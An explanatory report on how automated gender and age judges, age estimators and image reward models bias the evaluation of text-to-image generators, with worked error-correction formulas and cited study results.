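A male default might help explain why the judges in Lyu and colleagues' comparison misread so many women. A judge that answers "man" when a picture gives few clues will misread women but not men. But Marin-Llobet and colleagues tested none of those judges, and FairFace and MiVOLO, much simpler classifiers, showed the same gap. People also tend to see a man when the cues are weak, so annotators might not notice the error.

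### Judges from 2026

None of the judges in these three studies is a frontier model from 2026. Newer models probably read clear portraits at least as well as the open models that scored 100%, but it is harder to predict how they handle unclear ones.

Chakraborty and colleagues used two recent models, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5.5, as judges. They had no human labels for the pictures, so their results show how often the models' answers matched the prompts, not how accurate those answers were.

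Claude answered that a person's gender was unclear far more often for women than for men. Allowing that answer may prevent some wrong labels. But if viewers can tell that these people are women, Claude is still worse at recognising women, and the problem shows up as missing answers instead of wrong labels.

Lyu and colleagues have published their pictures and labels, so testing a current model on them would be fairly easy. The unclear pictures would be as useful as the clear ones, because they would show whether the model outputs "can't tell" when people can't tell either.

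### Learning ages from real faces

An age estimator is usually a neural network trained on photographs of people whose ages are known. Training adjusts the network to reduce the difference between its estimates and the recorded ages. *Explaining facial age estimation* (Rijo, 2026) describes how websites use these estimators. The software finds the face, checks that a living person is in front of the camera, estimates the age and compares it with a limit. The check for a living person does not apply to generated pictures, but the other steps work in the same way.

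A network trained on recorded ages predicts how old people are, but a generated person has only an apparent age. Ganel and colleagues measured a bias in viewers' age estimates, so a perfect estimator of real age could differ from a panel's estimate by several years for the same generated face. Training on viewers' estimates would avoid this mismatch.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs a continuing test of age estimators. Developers submit algorithms, and NIST runs them on about eleven million photographs from visa applications, arrests, border crossings and immigration offices. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024) reports the results, and its August 2025 update covers 33 algorithms. For people aged 18 to 24 in immigration-office photographs, the mean absolute error ranged from 2.2 to 5.9 years.

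The accuracy of age estimates depends heavily on the type of photograph. One algorithm was off by an average of 2.8 years for young adults in arrest photographs but by 10.5 years in visa photographs. Singal (2026) reports in *NIST age estimation results show why the best algorithm depends on the use case* that the ranking of algorithms also changes with the ages that matter most, the demographic group, the image resolution and the age limit. The top algorithm on NIST's list therefore may not be the best judge for generated faces.

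Error rates have almost always been higher for female faces than for male ones. NIST's summary of its 2024 results says this was also true in 2014 and that the reasons are unknown. On the visa photographs used in both tests, the lowest error fell from 4.3 years in 2014 to 3.1 in 2024. In February 2026, an algorithm from the company ROC reached 2.5 years for South Asian women, the lowest error for that group so far, according to Biometric Update's *ROC impresses in NIST biometric age estimation benchmark, Shufti makes debut*. Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reports that by May 2026 the gaps between demographic groups were also shrinking among the newest algorithms.

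An estimator can also be wrong about the same person repeatedly. The artist Noah Kalina has photographed himself daily since 2000, and NIST ran the algorithms on 1,991 of his self-portraits. The algorithms' average errors ranged from 3 to almost 11 years. The first six tested nearly always overestimated his age, and Hanaoka and colleagues don't know why.

When an age estimator is run on pictures of many different people, some of its errors cancel out in the average signed error. But if a generator has one standard look for a 60-year-old man, any error the estimator makes on that face will recur across the pictures, and adding more pictures won't remove it.

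### Seventeen, eighteen or twenty-five

Some images, such as alcohol advertisements, are acceptable only if everyone in them looks like an adult. Sexual content is the most serious case, and a company that runs an image generator must keep anyone who looks like a minor out of it. A safety filter that checks finished images must therefore judge whether each face looks 18 or older. Mistaking a minor for an adult can let through an image that should be blocked, while the opposite error can block a legitimate one.

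An error of two or three years is large for this purpose. Suppose that an estimator's errors follow a bell curve around the person's real age, with a mean absolute error of 2.5 years and so a standard deviation $\sigma$ of about 3.1. The chance that it places someone of age $a$ at or above a limit $T$ is

$$P = 1 - \Phi\left(\frac{T-a}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. With a limit of 18, the estimator would take a 17-year-old for an adult 37% of the time and a 20-year-old for a minor 26% of the time.

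Shops and websites commonly deal with this by setting the limit at 25, a policy called Challenge 25. Anyone who seems younger has to prove their age in another way. In the calculation above, only 0.5% of 17-year-olds would pass. Hanaoka and colleagues measured higher rates, from 1.9% with the best of the 33 algorithms to 52% with the worst, so large overestimates are evidently more common than a bell curve implies. Biometric Update reported that the lowest false positive rate in NIST's Challenge 25 test was 1.7% by May 2026, but didn't specify which ages that figure covers.

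Thirty of the 33 algorithms classified girls as 25 or older more often than they did boys, and the typical ratio was about three to one. The table shows results from five of the algorithms for people aged 14 to 17 in immigration-office photographs.

| Algorithm | Boys read as 25 or older | Girls read as 25 or older |
|---|---|---|
| Idemia 002 | 0.2% | 0.9% |
| Regula 000 | 0.3% | 1.2% |
| Yoti 003 | 0.8% | 5.6% |
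| Dermalog 002 | 3.4% | 16.7% |
| Neurotechnology 001 | 15.7% | 12.5% |

Hanaoka and colleagues warn that the mix of ages differs between groups, and 17-year-olds pass far more often than 14-year-olds. But even among 17-year-olds alone, girls generally passed more often than boys. The algorithms might overestimate girls' ages on average, or their estimates for girls might vary more. Either would make a filter more likely to miss a girl than a boy.

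Region of birth can matter even more. One algorithm estimated the age of 6% of 17-year-old males from Eastern Europe as 25 or older, compared with 84% of those from West Africa. The differences between regions were only a few percentage points for the best algorithms.

A higher limit catches more minors but also stops more adults. With one of Yoti's algorithms, raising the limit from 25 to 31 reduced a weighted rate of missed minors from 2.9% to 0.3%, while the share of adults who needed another check rose from 8.2% to 19.9%. In NIST's tests, separate yes-or-no classifiers trained for the age limit did no better than comparing an ordinary age estimate with the limit.

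A wide margin is harder to use for generated pictures. An adult customer whose age is estimated at 22 can show an identity card, but a generated person has no other proof of age, so the filter has to either block the picture or let it through. Regula's algorithm, one of the best, estimated only 12% of 20-year-olds to be 25 or older, so a filter with that limit would block the other 88%. Since generated people are mostly in their twenties and thirties, and the women usually look younger than the men, such a filter would probably block many ordinary pictures, especially of women.

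Distinguishing the ages of younger teenagers is even harder. According to Rijo, the British regulator Ofcom considers current methods reasonably good at separating adults from minors, but says far fewer methods can tell a 14-year-old from a 16-year-old.

### Do the figures hold for generated faces?

NIST's photographs all show real people, so its error rates may not carry over to generated images. Generated portraits often have smooth skin and flattering light, which could make an estimator guess too young. They can also exaggerate wrinkles, which could make it guess too old. One algorithm's error almost quadruples between two kinds of official photograph, so it might well differ on generated images too.

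Novikov and colleagues ran two estimators on generated faces but had no human estimates to check them against. Luo and colleagues had human labels for generated people, but their youngest age group runs up to 30, so a judge that estimated a 15-year-old's age as 28 would still be counted as correct.

A direct test would compare an estimator's age estimates with those of human viewers on generated faces that look about 14 to 24. For a filter, the share of viewers who see a minor would be more useful than their average age estimate, which can be above 18 even when several of them see a minor. The viewers would also need to come from several countries, because estimates of young women's ages vary widely by country.

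## How do a judge's mistakes distort the scores of generators?

A judge that misreads women more often than men can make a generator look worse at drawing women even when the generator draws both equally well. With CLIP's accuracies from the comparison by Lyu and colleagues, a generator that draws the wrong gender in 2% of pictures would have a measured error rate of 4.3% on requests for men and 11.6% on requests for women. A simple formula recovers the 2%, but only if someone has measured the judge's accuracy on the same kind of pictures. Judges can also distort a score by discarding pictures or by sharing a weakness with the generator.

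### How 2% becomes 11.6%

Suppose a generator receives 1,000 requests for a man and produces 980 men and 20 women. CLIP classifies 97.45% of men and 90.15% of women correctly, so it labels 18 of the 20 women and 25 of the 980 men as women. The score therefore counts 43 failures, but more than half of those images correctly show a man.

If the same generator gets 1,000 requests for a woman, it draws 980 women and 20 men. CLIP correctly labels 19 of the men but also labels 97 of the women as men. It therefore counts 116 failures, but about five in six of those images show a woman, as requested.

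In general, let $w$ be the true wrong-gender rate, $a_r$ the judge's accuracy on the requested gender and $a_o$ its accuracy on the other one. The observed rate is

$$w_{\text{obs}} = w\,a_o + (1-w)(1-a_r) = (1-a_r) + J\,w, \qquad J = a_r + a_o - 1$$

$J$, known as Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses at random. For CLIP it is 0.876.

A flawless generator would score $1-a_r$. With CLIP as the judge, that is 2.55% for men and 9.85% for women, so the judge alone creates a gap of 7.3 points. The gap is the same whatever the generator's error rate, as long as that rate is equal for both genders.

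A judge's mistakes can also hide a real gap. If a generator drew 10.3% of requested men as women and 2% of requested women as men, CLIP would report an error rate of 11.6% for both. Anyone relying on CLIP would conclude that the generator treats men and women alike, although it gets men wrong about five times as often.

### Recovering the true rate

Solving the equation for $w$ gives

$$w = \frac{w_{\text{obs}} - (1-a_r)}{J}$$

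For men this is (4.30 − 2.55) / 0.876, and for women (11.60 − 9.85) / 0.876. Both come to 2%.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) credits this correction to Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978. It is a standard way to estimate how many people have a disease from the results of an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends using it when a language model grades other models' answers, and estimating the judge's accuracies from a sample labelled by people, called a calibration set.

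The correction also works on generated faces. Teo, Abdollahzadeh and Cheung (2023), in *On Measuring Fairness in Generative Models*, had people label about 9,000 pictures from each of two face generators and about 2,000 from Stable Diffusion. Women made up 64.2% of the faces from one generator, StyleGAN2. A classifier with an average accuracy of about 97% put the share at 61.0%, and the correction raised that estimate to 63.8%.

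An error of 0.4 percentage points hardly matters when the true share is 64%, but it would be a fifth of a wrong-gender rate of 2%. The correction is therefore much better suited to measuring skewed defaults than rare errors.

The sampling error is larger still. Lyu and colleagues measured CLIP's accuracy on about 1,441 women, which leaves a margin of about 1.5 points either way. The correction widens that to 1.7 points, and scoring only 1,000 pictures adds more uncertainty. For requests for women, the corrected rate would be 2% with a combined margin of about 2.8 points, so the data would fit anything from no errors to almost 5%. Scoring more pictures would shrink the combined margin, but not below 1.7 points unless people also label more women.

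With such wide margins, the corrected rate can be negative. *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) explains that this happens whenever the observed rate is lower than the judge's false-positive rate, which here is $1-a_r$. Researchers often replace negative results with zero. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) does this in a study that used GPT-5.4 to decide whether two reviewer comments were similar. Any observed rate below 3.2% became zero, a threshold estimated from three mistakes in 94 labelled pairs.

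Replacing negative values with zero makes the average result too high, because it removes errors in only one direction. In simulations in *Estimating SARS-CoV-2 Seroprevalence* (2021), the correction overestimated the true rate when that rate was at most 5% and the test correctly cleared at most 95% of people without the condition. CLIP is below that 95% threshold on requests for women, clearing only 90.15% of correctly drawn women. Researchers who compare many generators should publish the negative values too.

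### An impossible score for SDXL

BLIP-2 misclassified 1.18% of the men and 11.67% of the women in Lyu and colleagues' pictures. With those error rates, a flawless generator would still receive an error score of about 6.4% on an even mix of requests for men and women. But when Zhao and colleagues used BLIP-2 to judge SDXL's pictures of men and women at work, the score was only 2.35%. Correcting that score for BLIP-2's mistakes gives an impossible error rate of −4.7%.

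A generator's errors can only raise the score, as long as the judge does better than chance. BLIP-2's average error on Zhao and colleagues' pictures was therefore probably no higher than about 2.35%, less than half the error that Lyu and colleagues' figures imply. Wu and colleagues measured a score of 0% for SDXL with BLIP-2.

One likely reason is that only Zhao and colleagues' prompts named a gender. SDXL may draw a more typically feminine person for the prompt "a woman" than when it happens to draw a woman for "a person". If so, a judge's accuracy on neutral prompts doesn't apply to prompts that name a gender, even for the same generator.

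CLIP's accuracy varies even more. Teo and colleagues found that it made more errors on men than on women in Stable Diffusion portraits, correctly classifying 97 to 98% of men and 99 to 100% of women. They used close-ups of faces, which they first converted to greyscale, and a smaller version of CLIP than Lyu and colleagues did.

This reverses the false gap. When the judge is 99.8% accurate on women and 97.5% accurate on men, the generator that is wrong 2% of the time gets a measured error rate of 4.4% on requests for men and 2.1% on requests for women. A researcher who corrected the 2.1% using Lyu and colleagues' accuracies would get an error rate of −8.8%.

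Teo and colleagues argue that a classifier's accuracy on real photographs is a good substitute for its accuracy on generated images. One of their classifiers correctly identified 94.7% of women in photographs and 94.0% in StyleGAN2's images. However, StyleGAN2 and the classifier were both trained on the same collection of celebrity portraits, so the generated images were unusually similar to the photographs. Even that 0.7-point difference would shift a corrected wrong-gender rate by about the same amount, a third of the 2% in the example.

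A benchmark therefore needs human labels for some of its own pictures, including enough pictures of men and enough of women to measure the judge's accuracy on each group.

### Does the ranking survive?

People often care less about a generator's exact error rate than about which of two generators is better. If the judge is equally accurate on both generators' pictures, the term $1-a_r$ cancels, and the observed difference is $J$ times the true one. With CLIP, a true difference of 5 points would appear as about 4.4, and the better generator would still score better.

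Teo and colleagues are more pessimistic. They point out that some papers on reducing gender skew reported relative improvements of 0.3 to 2.4%, while the measured shares were off by about 5%. But much of that error may cancel in a before-and-after comparison. When Teo and colleagues re-evaluated one such method, the classifier's estimate of the more common gender's share fell from 72.7% to 68.0%. The corrected share fell from 73.8% to 69.0%, so the improvement hardly changed.

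The ranking of generators can change if the judge is less accurate on one generator's pictures. Suppose generator A gets 3% of requests for women wrong and draws mostly women with long hair, and the judge classifies 98% of its women correctly. Generator B gets only 1% wrong but draws more women with short hair, and the judge classifies 93% of its women correctly. If the judge is 97.45% accurate on men, the measured error rate is 4.9% for A and 7.9% for B. B gets the worse score despite making fewer errors because it draws a wider range of women, and the judge misclassifies more of them.

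Correcting both scores with the accuracies measured on A's pictures makes this slightly worse, giving 3.0% for A and 6.2% for B. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a severe case from a test of two language models on biology questions. Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but the judge's raw labels made it look 12.7 points less accurate. Correcting both models' scores with the same judge accuracies made it look 33 points less accurate, with a confidence interval that excluded zero.

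The judge in that test was very poor, with a $J$ of 0.09 for Gemma 3's answers and 0.38 for Qwen's. Dividing by such small numbers magnifies every mismatch. Gender judges usually have a $J$ near 0.9, so dividing by it magnifies mismatches very little. But generators often differ by only a point or two in wrong-gender rate, and Fiedler found that near-ties are easily distorted even with a better judge. On mathematics questions, the two language models were practically tied, but the shared correction put one 6 to 9 points behind.

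Fiedler recommends measuring the judge's accuracy separately for each model and reporting $J$, together with the difference in $J$ between the models. The method that did best in the tests, PPI++, starts from the human labels instead of the judge's:

$$\hat{w} = \bar{w}_{\text{human}} + \lambda\,(w_{\text{judge, all}} - w_{\text{judge, sample}})$$

People label a sample of one generator's pictures, which gives the rate $\bar{w}_{\text{human}}$. The judge labels both the sample and the full set, and the difference between its two rates is used to adjust the human rate. If the judge is poor, the weight $\lambda$ on this adjustment shrinks towards zero and the estimate relies almost entirely on the human labels. On the biology questions, PPI++ identified the better model but put its lead at 13 to 15 points instead of 4.8.

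For rare errors, the human-labelled sample has to be large. If a generator is wrong 2% of the time, 500 labelled pictures contain about ten errors, and the human-labelled error rate alone has a margin of about 1.2 percentage points either way.

### Pictures that the judge throws away

A judge can label pictures accurately and still produce a misleading score if it leaves out many of them. Lyu and colleagues' comparison included CLIP-Prob, a variant of CLIP that drops pictures without a detectable face and pictures on which CLIP is less than 90% confident. It labelled 98.2% of the remaining clear pictures correctly, the best result of any judge tested, but it discarded 80.9% of the clear pictures (4,244).

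Lyu and colleagues then calculated a bias score for each generator. For each prompt, they divided the difference between the number of men and the number of women by the total, then averaged the results over all prompts. A score of 0 means every prompt produced equal numbers of men and women, and 1 means each prompt produced only one gender.

| Generator | Score from human labels | Score from CLIP-Prob | Overstated by |
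|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL | 0.752 | 0.820 | 9.04% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 0.730 | 0.794 | 8.77% |
| Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0 | 0.631 | 0.801 | 26.95% |

Dreamlike was the least skewed of the three, but CLIP-Prob ranked it as the second most skewed.

The small number of pictures kept can explain much of this. Each prompt had 20 pictures, and CLIP-Prob kept only three or four on average. If a generator draws men and women with equal odds, the expected score for a prompt is 0.18 with 20 pictures but 0.38 with four, because small samples are more often lopsided by chance. A prompt that always produces men scores 1 either way. More of Dreamlike's prompts produced a mix of men and women, so even discarding pictures at random would have raised its score the most.

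Judges that look for a face first did much better. FairFace kept 98.4% of the clear pictures and removed 71.6% of the unclear ones. BLIP-2, which has no such step, labelled 63.7% of the clear pictures and 61.7% of the unclear ones, so whether it gave an answer barely depended on whether people could tell the person's gender.

An overall bias score can also be accurate only because errors on individual prompts cancel out. MiVOLO's overall scores were within 3% of the human ones for all three generators. But on individual SDXL prompts, its scores were off by an average of 0.158, compared with 0.092 for FairFace, on a scale from −1 (all women) to 1 (all men). A benchmark that reports results for nurses and engineers separately would do better with FairFace, even though MiVOLO came closer overall for SDXL.

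All of these scores measure skew on neutral prompts, but a judge can also distort a wrong-gender rate, which is the share of pictures that show the wrong gender. Discarding pictures at random would make this rate less precise but wouldn't bias it. The rate does shift if the judge discards one gender more often, as BLIP-2 did when it labelled about 69% of the pictures that clearly showed men but only half of those that clearly showed women. At those labelling rates, a generator that is wrong 2% of the time would score 1.5% on requests for men and 2.7% on requests for women, even if BLIP-2 made no mistakes on the pictures it labelled.

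### When the generator and the judge both contain CLIP

The correction assumes that the judge identifies women in images equally well whether the prompt asked for a woman or the generator drew one by mistake. That may not be true when CLIP judges a generator that uses CLIP's text encoder, as SDXL does.

Suppose a generator and its judge both use CLIP, and CLIP associates electricians so strongly with men that the word "woman" has little effect in the prompt "a woman who works as an electrician". The generator might draw a person with a hard hat and few feminine features, whom most viewers would still see as a woman. The judge might classify her as a man because of the same association, which would make the generator look worse than it is.

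It could also hide errors. If a generator draws a woman in 2% of the pictures that should show a man, and CLIP detects only half of these errors instead of 90%, the observed rate falls from 4.3% to 3.5%. The correction still uses 90.15%, so it gives 1.1%, about half the true rate.

The problem is most obvious when developers use CLIP both to select pictures and to score them. If the prompt asks for a man and they discard every picture that CLIP doesn't label as one, the measured wrong-gender rate will be 0%, even if the generator drew women half the time. With Lyu and colleagues' accuracies, about 9% of the remaining pictures would still show women. Training a generator to raise its CLIP score could have a similar effect, because it doesn't penalize errors that CLIP misses.

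The experiments covered here offer only indirect evidence of shared errors. In Zhao and colleagues' test of DeAR, altering the encoded prompt raised SDXL's wrong-gender rate to 44.64%, so a weakness in the encoder can cause errors in the image. But BLIP-2 judged the images, so the result doesn't show that CLIP would have missed those errors.

Lyu and colleagues' results show no sign that CLIP is a worse judge of images from generators that also use CLIP. All three of their generators use a CLIP text encoder, and CLIP still classified women more accurately than FairFace, MiVOLO or Face++ did. However, their prompts didn't specify a gender, so the generators made no wrong-gender errors that CLIP could have missed.

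A direct test would need pictures that people have already marked as right or wrong. Researchers could compare how often CLIP misclassifies women the generator drew by mistake with how often it misclassifies women drawn on request, then repeat the comparison with a judge that doesn't contain CLIP. They could start with the 123 wrong pictures that Lian and colleagues' annotators found. Those pictures came from the five prompts with the lowest CLIP scores, which suggests that CLIP can detect some of these errors.

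### Dividing an age error in two

For a single picture, the measured age error is the sum of two errors:

$$\underbrace{\text{estimated} - \text{prompted}}_{\text{measured error}} = \underbrace{(\text{apparent} - \text{prompted})}_{\text{generator}} + \underbrace{(\text{estimated} - \text{apparent})}_{\text{estimator}}$$

Over many pictures, the estimator's average signed error is added to the generator's. If the estimator's ages are two years too low on average, the generator's faces will be measured as two years younger, on average, than they look to viewers.

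The typical sizes of the errors don't add up in the same way, because some errors cancel. Root mean squared errors are the most convenient measure here. If $G$ is the generator's, $E$ the estimator's and $D$ the measured one, then

$$D^2 = G^2 + E^2 + 2\rho\,G E$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two errors (assuming that both average zero). If they are independent, $\rho$ is zero and the last term disappears.

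*Can Text-to-Image Generative Models Accurately Depict Age?* reports a root mean squared error of 5.92 years for FLUX.1's faces, as measured by the age estimator JAM. If JAM's own error were 5 years, the generator's error would be $\sqrt{5.92^2 - 5^2}$, or about 3.2 years. The 5-year figure is an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it. The table repeats the calculation for other assumed values and for MiVOLO, which measured an error of 6.73 years on the same pictures.

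| Assumed estimator error | Generator's part, from JAM | Generator's part, from MiVOLO |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 5.1 years | 6.0 years |
| 4 years | 4.4 years | 5.4 years |
| 5 years | 3.2 years | 4.5 years |
| 5.5 years | 2.2 years | 3.9 years |
| 6 years | impossible | 3.0 years |

JAM and MiVOLO estimated ages from the same faces, so the generator's contribution to the measured error must be the same for both. If the estimators' errors are independent of the generator's, they can't both be 5 years. If JAM's error is 5 years, MiVOLO's must be about 5.9 years.

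The estimator's errors are also probably not independent of the generator's. When its confidence is low, an estimator tends to predict ages nearer the middle of the range. If FLUX.1 draws a 60-year-old who looks 70, the estimator might predict 65, which hides half of the generator's error. If the correlation between the two errors is −0.3, the generator's part rises from 3.2 to 5.0 years. The opposite happens when one feature pushes both errors in the same direction. For example, unusually smooth skin might make a face look too young to viewers and lead the estimator to predict an even younger age. With a correlation of +0.3, the generator's part falls to 2.0 years.

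An estimator's error on real photographs isn't a safe substitute for $E$ either. Novikov and colleagues report that JAM follows age fairly consistently in real photographs but is much more erratic on generated faces. They attribute this to the generators, but the cause could equally be that JAM is less accurate on pictures unlike its training data.

The same doubt applies to *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?*, which mostly attributes FairFace's confusion of neighbouring age groups to the pictures. When the researchers looked at the faces themselves, they often couldn't tell the requested teenagers from the requested young adults, and middle-aged people looked older in pictures from Kolors, SANA and FLUX than in those from Qwen and Wan2.1. The explanation is plausible, but their inspection doesn't show how many of the disagreements were FairFace's errors.

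Viewers' estimates for a sample of the faces would measure the generator's error and the estimator's error separately. Without them, researchers can compare two estimators. If the estimators' own errors are unrelated to each other and to the generator's, the errors measured with them share only the generator's error, so their covariance equals $G^2$. Novikov and colleagues could calculate this from the estimates they already have. But two estimators trained on similar photographs probably make some of the same mistakes, and this method would attribute those to the generator.

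## Do image-quality scores favour some genders and ages?

Several widely used reward models give higher scores to images of one gender, but which gender depends on the model. In the studies below, ImageReward, CLIP and an early version of HPS mostly favoured men, while PickScore and a later version of HPS favoured women and younger faces. Generators optimised for one of these scores usually shift towards the group that score favours. Most of the evidence comes from prompts that named no gender or age, so it shows how the scores change a generator's defaults. Their effect on errors when a prompt asks for, say, a 60-year-old man is still unknown.

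### From choices to scores

Developers adjust a reward model until its scores predict which pictures people chose. A common formula for the chance that people prefer picture A to picture B is

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

where $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the two scores. Suppose that two pictures of a nurse differ only in gender and people choose the woman 55% of the time. The best-fitting scores put her ahead by 0.2. A program that keeps the higher-scoring picture will then keep the woman every time, so a slight preference among people has become a fixed rule.

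People's choices depend on who is in the picture. Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026), in *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, had 47 participants rank sets of four faces. They believed all the faces were AI-generated, but half were real photographs. Among the real photographs, participants tended to give higher ranks to the faces they found more attractive. They did this even when asked to judge image quality, although the effect was stronger when they were asked for their aesthetic preference. Participants rated attractiveness after ranking the same faces, so their rankings may have influenced their ratings.

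Public leaderboards use choices like these to rank generators by Elo rating, a system from chess. Mannering and colleagues simulated a contest between less attractive real faces and more attractive generated ones. The generated faces finished about 124 Elo points ahead, which corresponds to winning two comparisons in three. When the real faces were the more attractive ones, they led by only 12 points, but the average gap in attractiveness was also smaller, at 10 points out of 100 rather than 34. Because the researchers chose the match-ups, the simulation shows that differences in attractiveness could distort a leaderboard, but not how much they distort any existing one.

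In *From Preferences to Prejudice*, Cai, Qiu and colleagues (2025) looked for gender preferences in two collections of human choices between images, HPDv2 (used to train HPSv2.0) and Pick-a-Pic (used to train PickScore). They took pairs in which one picture showed a man and the other a woman, and grouped them by activity, such as baking or reading. People chose the man more often for 18 of 26 activities in HPDv2, but the woman more often for 11 of 18 in Pick-a-Pic.

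The Pick-a-Pic result is weak evidence. If people had no preference and the activities were independent, a split at least as uneven as 11 to 7 would occur about half the time. For the 18 to 8 split in HPDv2, the chance is about 8%.

### Comparing scores for men and women

Cai and colleagues then tested the reward models themselves. They used FLUX to generate pictures of men and women from seven ethnic groups doing 42 activities, with 100 pictures per prompt. When they scored the pictures, they left the gender out of the prompt, so a man and a woman matched it equally well. The scores were standardised, and a positive gap means that men scored higher:

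- HPSv2.0: +0.60
- CLIP: −0.07
- HPSv2.1: −0.10
- PickScore: −0.12

HPSv2.0, HPSv2.1 and PickScore are versions of CLIP trained further on human choices. That training shifted HPSv2.0's scores strongly towards men but barely changed the gender gap in the other two. HPSv2.1's developers haven't released its training data, so outsiders can't easily tell why the two HPS versions differ.

FLUX might draw women in better light or with fewer flaws, which would raise their scores for reasons unrelated to gender. But all four reward models scored the same pictures, so this can't explain a difference of 0.7 between two versions of HPS. It could explain the small gaps in the other three models' scores.

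In *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference*, Xu (2026) lightened and darkened the skin in pictures of faces and scored the results with the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor, a model that rates how attractive an image is without reading the prompt. On faces generated by SDXL, the predictor clearly favoured darker skin. On 210 real faces, it favoured lighter skin, and the effect was 6.5 times smaller. The scores of the real faces mostly fell whether Xu lightened or darkened the skin, and changing the brightness of everything except the skin lowered them by a similar amount.

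Xu proposes that in tests of this kind, the researcher must be able to change the attribute alone, avoid visibly damaging the picture, and measure the change on a continuous scale. Skin lightness meets all three conditions. Age probably doesn't, because making a person look older changes the skin, hair and face shape together. Gender has the same problem.

One finding by Abdel Magid and colleagues largely avoids this problem. They used five reward models to score sets of generated pictures that differed mainly in the person's race or gender. One set contained plain faces, which they scored against prompts for many occupations. The gender gap in the scores followed the share of women in each occupation in US labour statistics, with men scoring higher for jobs done mostly by men and women scoring higher for jobs done mostly by women. A difference in picture quality can't produce this pattern,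 because better-made pictures of women would have given women the same advantage in every job.

However, men still scored higher in many jobs done mostly by women, while there was no similar pattern of women scoring higher in jobs done mostly by men. Differences between the pictures could explain part of this imbalance. The gender gaps were also smaller in a second set of pictures that showed uniforms and workplaces. The person's gender seems to affect the score less when the picture contains more evidence of the job.

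### Scores for younger faces

The best evidence on age comes from edited portraits. Mannering and colleagues took 100 face photographs and used a generative model to change one of 40 attributes at a time by varying amounts, making 16,000 pictures. They scored each picture against the caption "a photo of a face" and calculated the correlation between the score and the strength of the edit. For PickScore, the correlation was 0.64 for "attractive" and 0.56 for "young". For HPSv3, a newer version of HPS, the correlations were 0.52 and 0.37.

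Xu's finding that scores fall after any alteration can't explain this by itself, because the correlation would be near zero if PickScore fell equally for edits towards youth and towards age. But the editing model may make young faces more convincingly than old ones, in which case higher scores for clean pictures would look like a preference for youth. Mannering and colleagues also acknowledge that an edit can change attributes other than the intended one, so an "attractive" edit may also make a face younger.

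They used real photographs to check for the first problem, and chose HPSv3 because it was the only one of these preference models trained partly on real pictures. Its scores still rose with attractiveness, but the correlation was lower, at 0.35. "Young" wasn't among the five attributes that best predicted the score. That doesn't rule out a preference for youth, since the method tends to drop an attribute that overlaps with a stronger one, and attractiveness and youth probably overlap. So there is better evidence that reward models favour attractive faces than that they favour young ones.

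### Why one study found more men and another more women

A reward model can also change a picture as the generator makes it. Two studies, one by Abdel Magid and colleagues and the other by Mannering and colleagues, got results that seem to conflict using a method called ReNO. This method leaves the generator unchanged and repeatedly adjusts the random noise it starts from so that the finished picture scores higher.

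| | Abdel Magid and colleagues | Mannering and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model | ImageReward and CLIP | HPSv2.1 |
| Prompts | 15 occupations, no gender | a face, an attractive face, an unattractive face |
| Starting picture | chosen to show a particular gender and race | whatever the generator drew |
| Gender classifier | CLIP, using portraits of real people for comparison | a classifier trained on FairFace |
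| Main change | women became men in over 39% (ImageReward) and 26% (CLIP) of cases | 61 men became women, 3 women became men |

The reward model is probably the main reason for the difference. In Mannering and colleagues' own test with edited faces, CLIP's score rose when they made a face more male (a correlation of 0.28) and fell with heavy make-up (−0.33). ImageReward's score fell with a necklace (−0.34), and PickScore's rose with lipstick (0.51). If they had optimised their pictures with CLIP or ImageReward, they might well have found a shift towards men too.

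The prompts also affect the results. Abdel Magid and colleagues used occupations including firefighter, pilot, taxi driver and software developer, for which a score that follows the makeup of the workforce would favour images of men. They also used nurse, secretary and housekeeper, so the overall result depends partly on the mix of jobs. A prompt for "a face" has no such association, so a general preference for attractive or feminine faces could have more effect on the score.

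The starting pictures may have added to the shift towards men. Abdel Magid and colleagues first adjusted the noise over 400 steps to get a woman from the prompt "photo of a doctor". Such a picture might be unstable and return to the generator's usual male doctor once the noise changes again, whichever reward is used. This can't fully explain the changes they observed, at least for race, because the same procedure turned 89% of the non-white people white with HPS but only 36% with CLIP.

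The classifiers could also have mislabelled some people, and for the 26% figure, CLIP was both the reward model and the classifier. But labelling errors are unlikely to explain a ratio of 61 to 3.

In Mannering and colleagues' test, most of the 300 faces stayed in the same age group, but nearly all those that changed looked younger, especially in the group aged 16 to 24. The researchers also used PickScore to fine-tune a small face generator. Fine-tuning permanently changes the generator rather than a single picture. Afterwards, the generator produced younger and more feminine faces from the same starting noise.

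In a separate experiment by Abdel Magid and colleagues, optimising for PickScore raised the share of pictures that a classifier flagged as sexual or otherwise unsafe by 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men.

### Reversing the labels

The most direct evidence that human choices can change a generator comes from video. Cai and colleagues fine-tuned one video generator with different reward models, then prompted each version with an ethnicity and an activity but no gender. They also trained two reward models of their own. For one, they labelled the picture of the man as better in 2.94 million pairs of a man and a woman, and for the other they labelled the picture of the woman as better.

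| Reward model used for tuning | Gap in score (positive favours men) | Men in the videos |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 90% |
| HPSv2.0 | +0.60 | 96% |
| HPSv2.1 | −0.10 | 61% |
| PickScore | −0.12 | 69% |
| Trained to favour men | +1.53 | 98% |
| Trained to favour women | −0.74 | 65% |

(The shares of men follow from the published gender scores, which are the share of men minus the share of women.)

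The labels for the last two reward models favoured different genders, and the resulting generators differed by 33 percentage points. Three vision-language models classified the gender of the people in the videos. Such models tend to default to "male" when gender is unclear, but in a check of 400 videos they matched the human majority 99% of the time.

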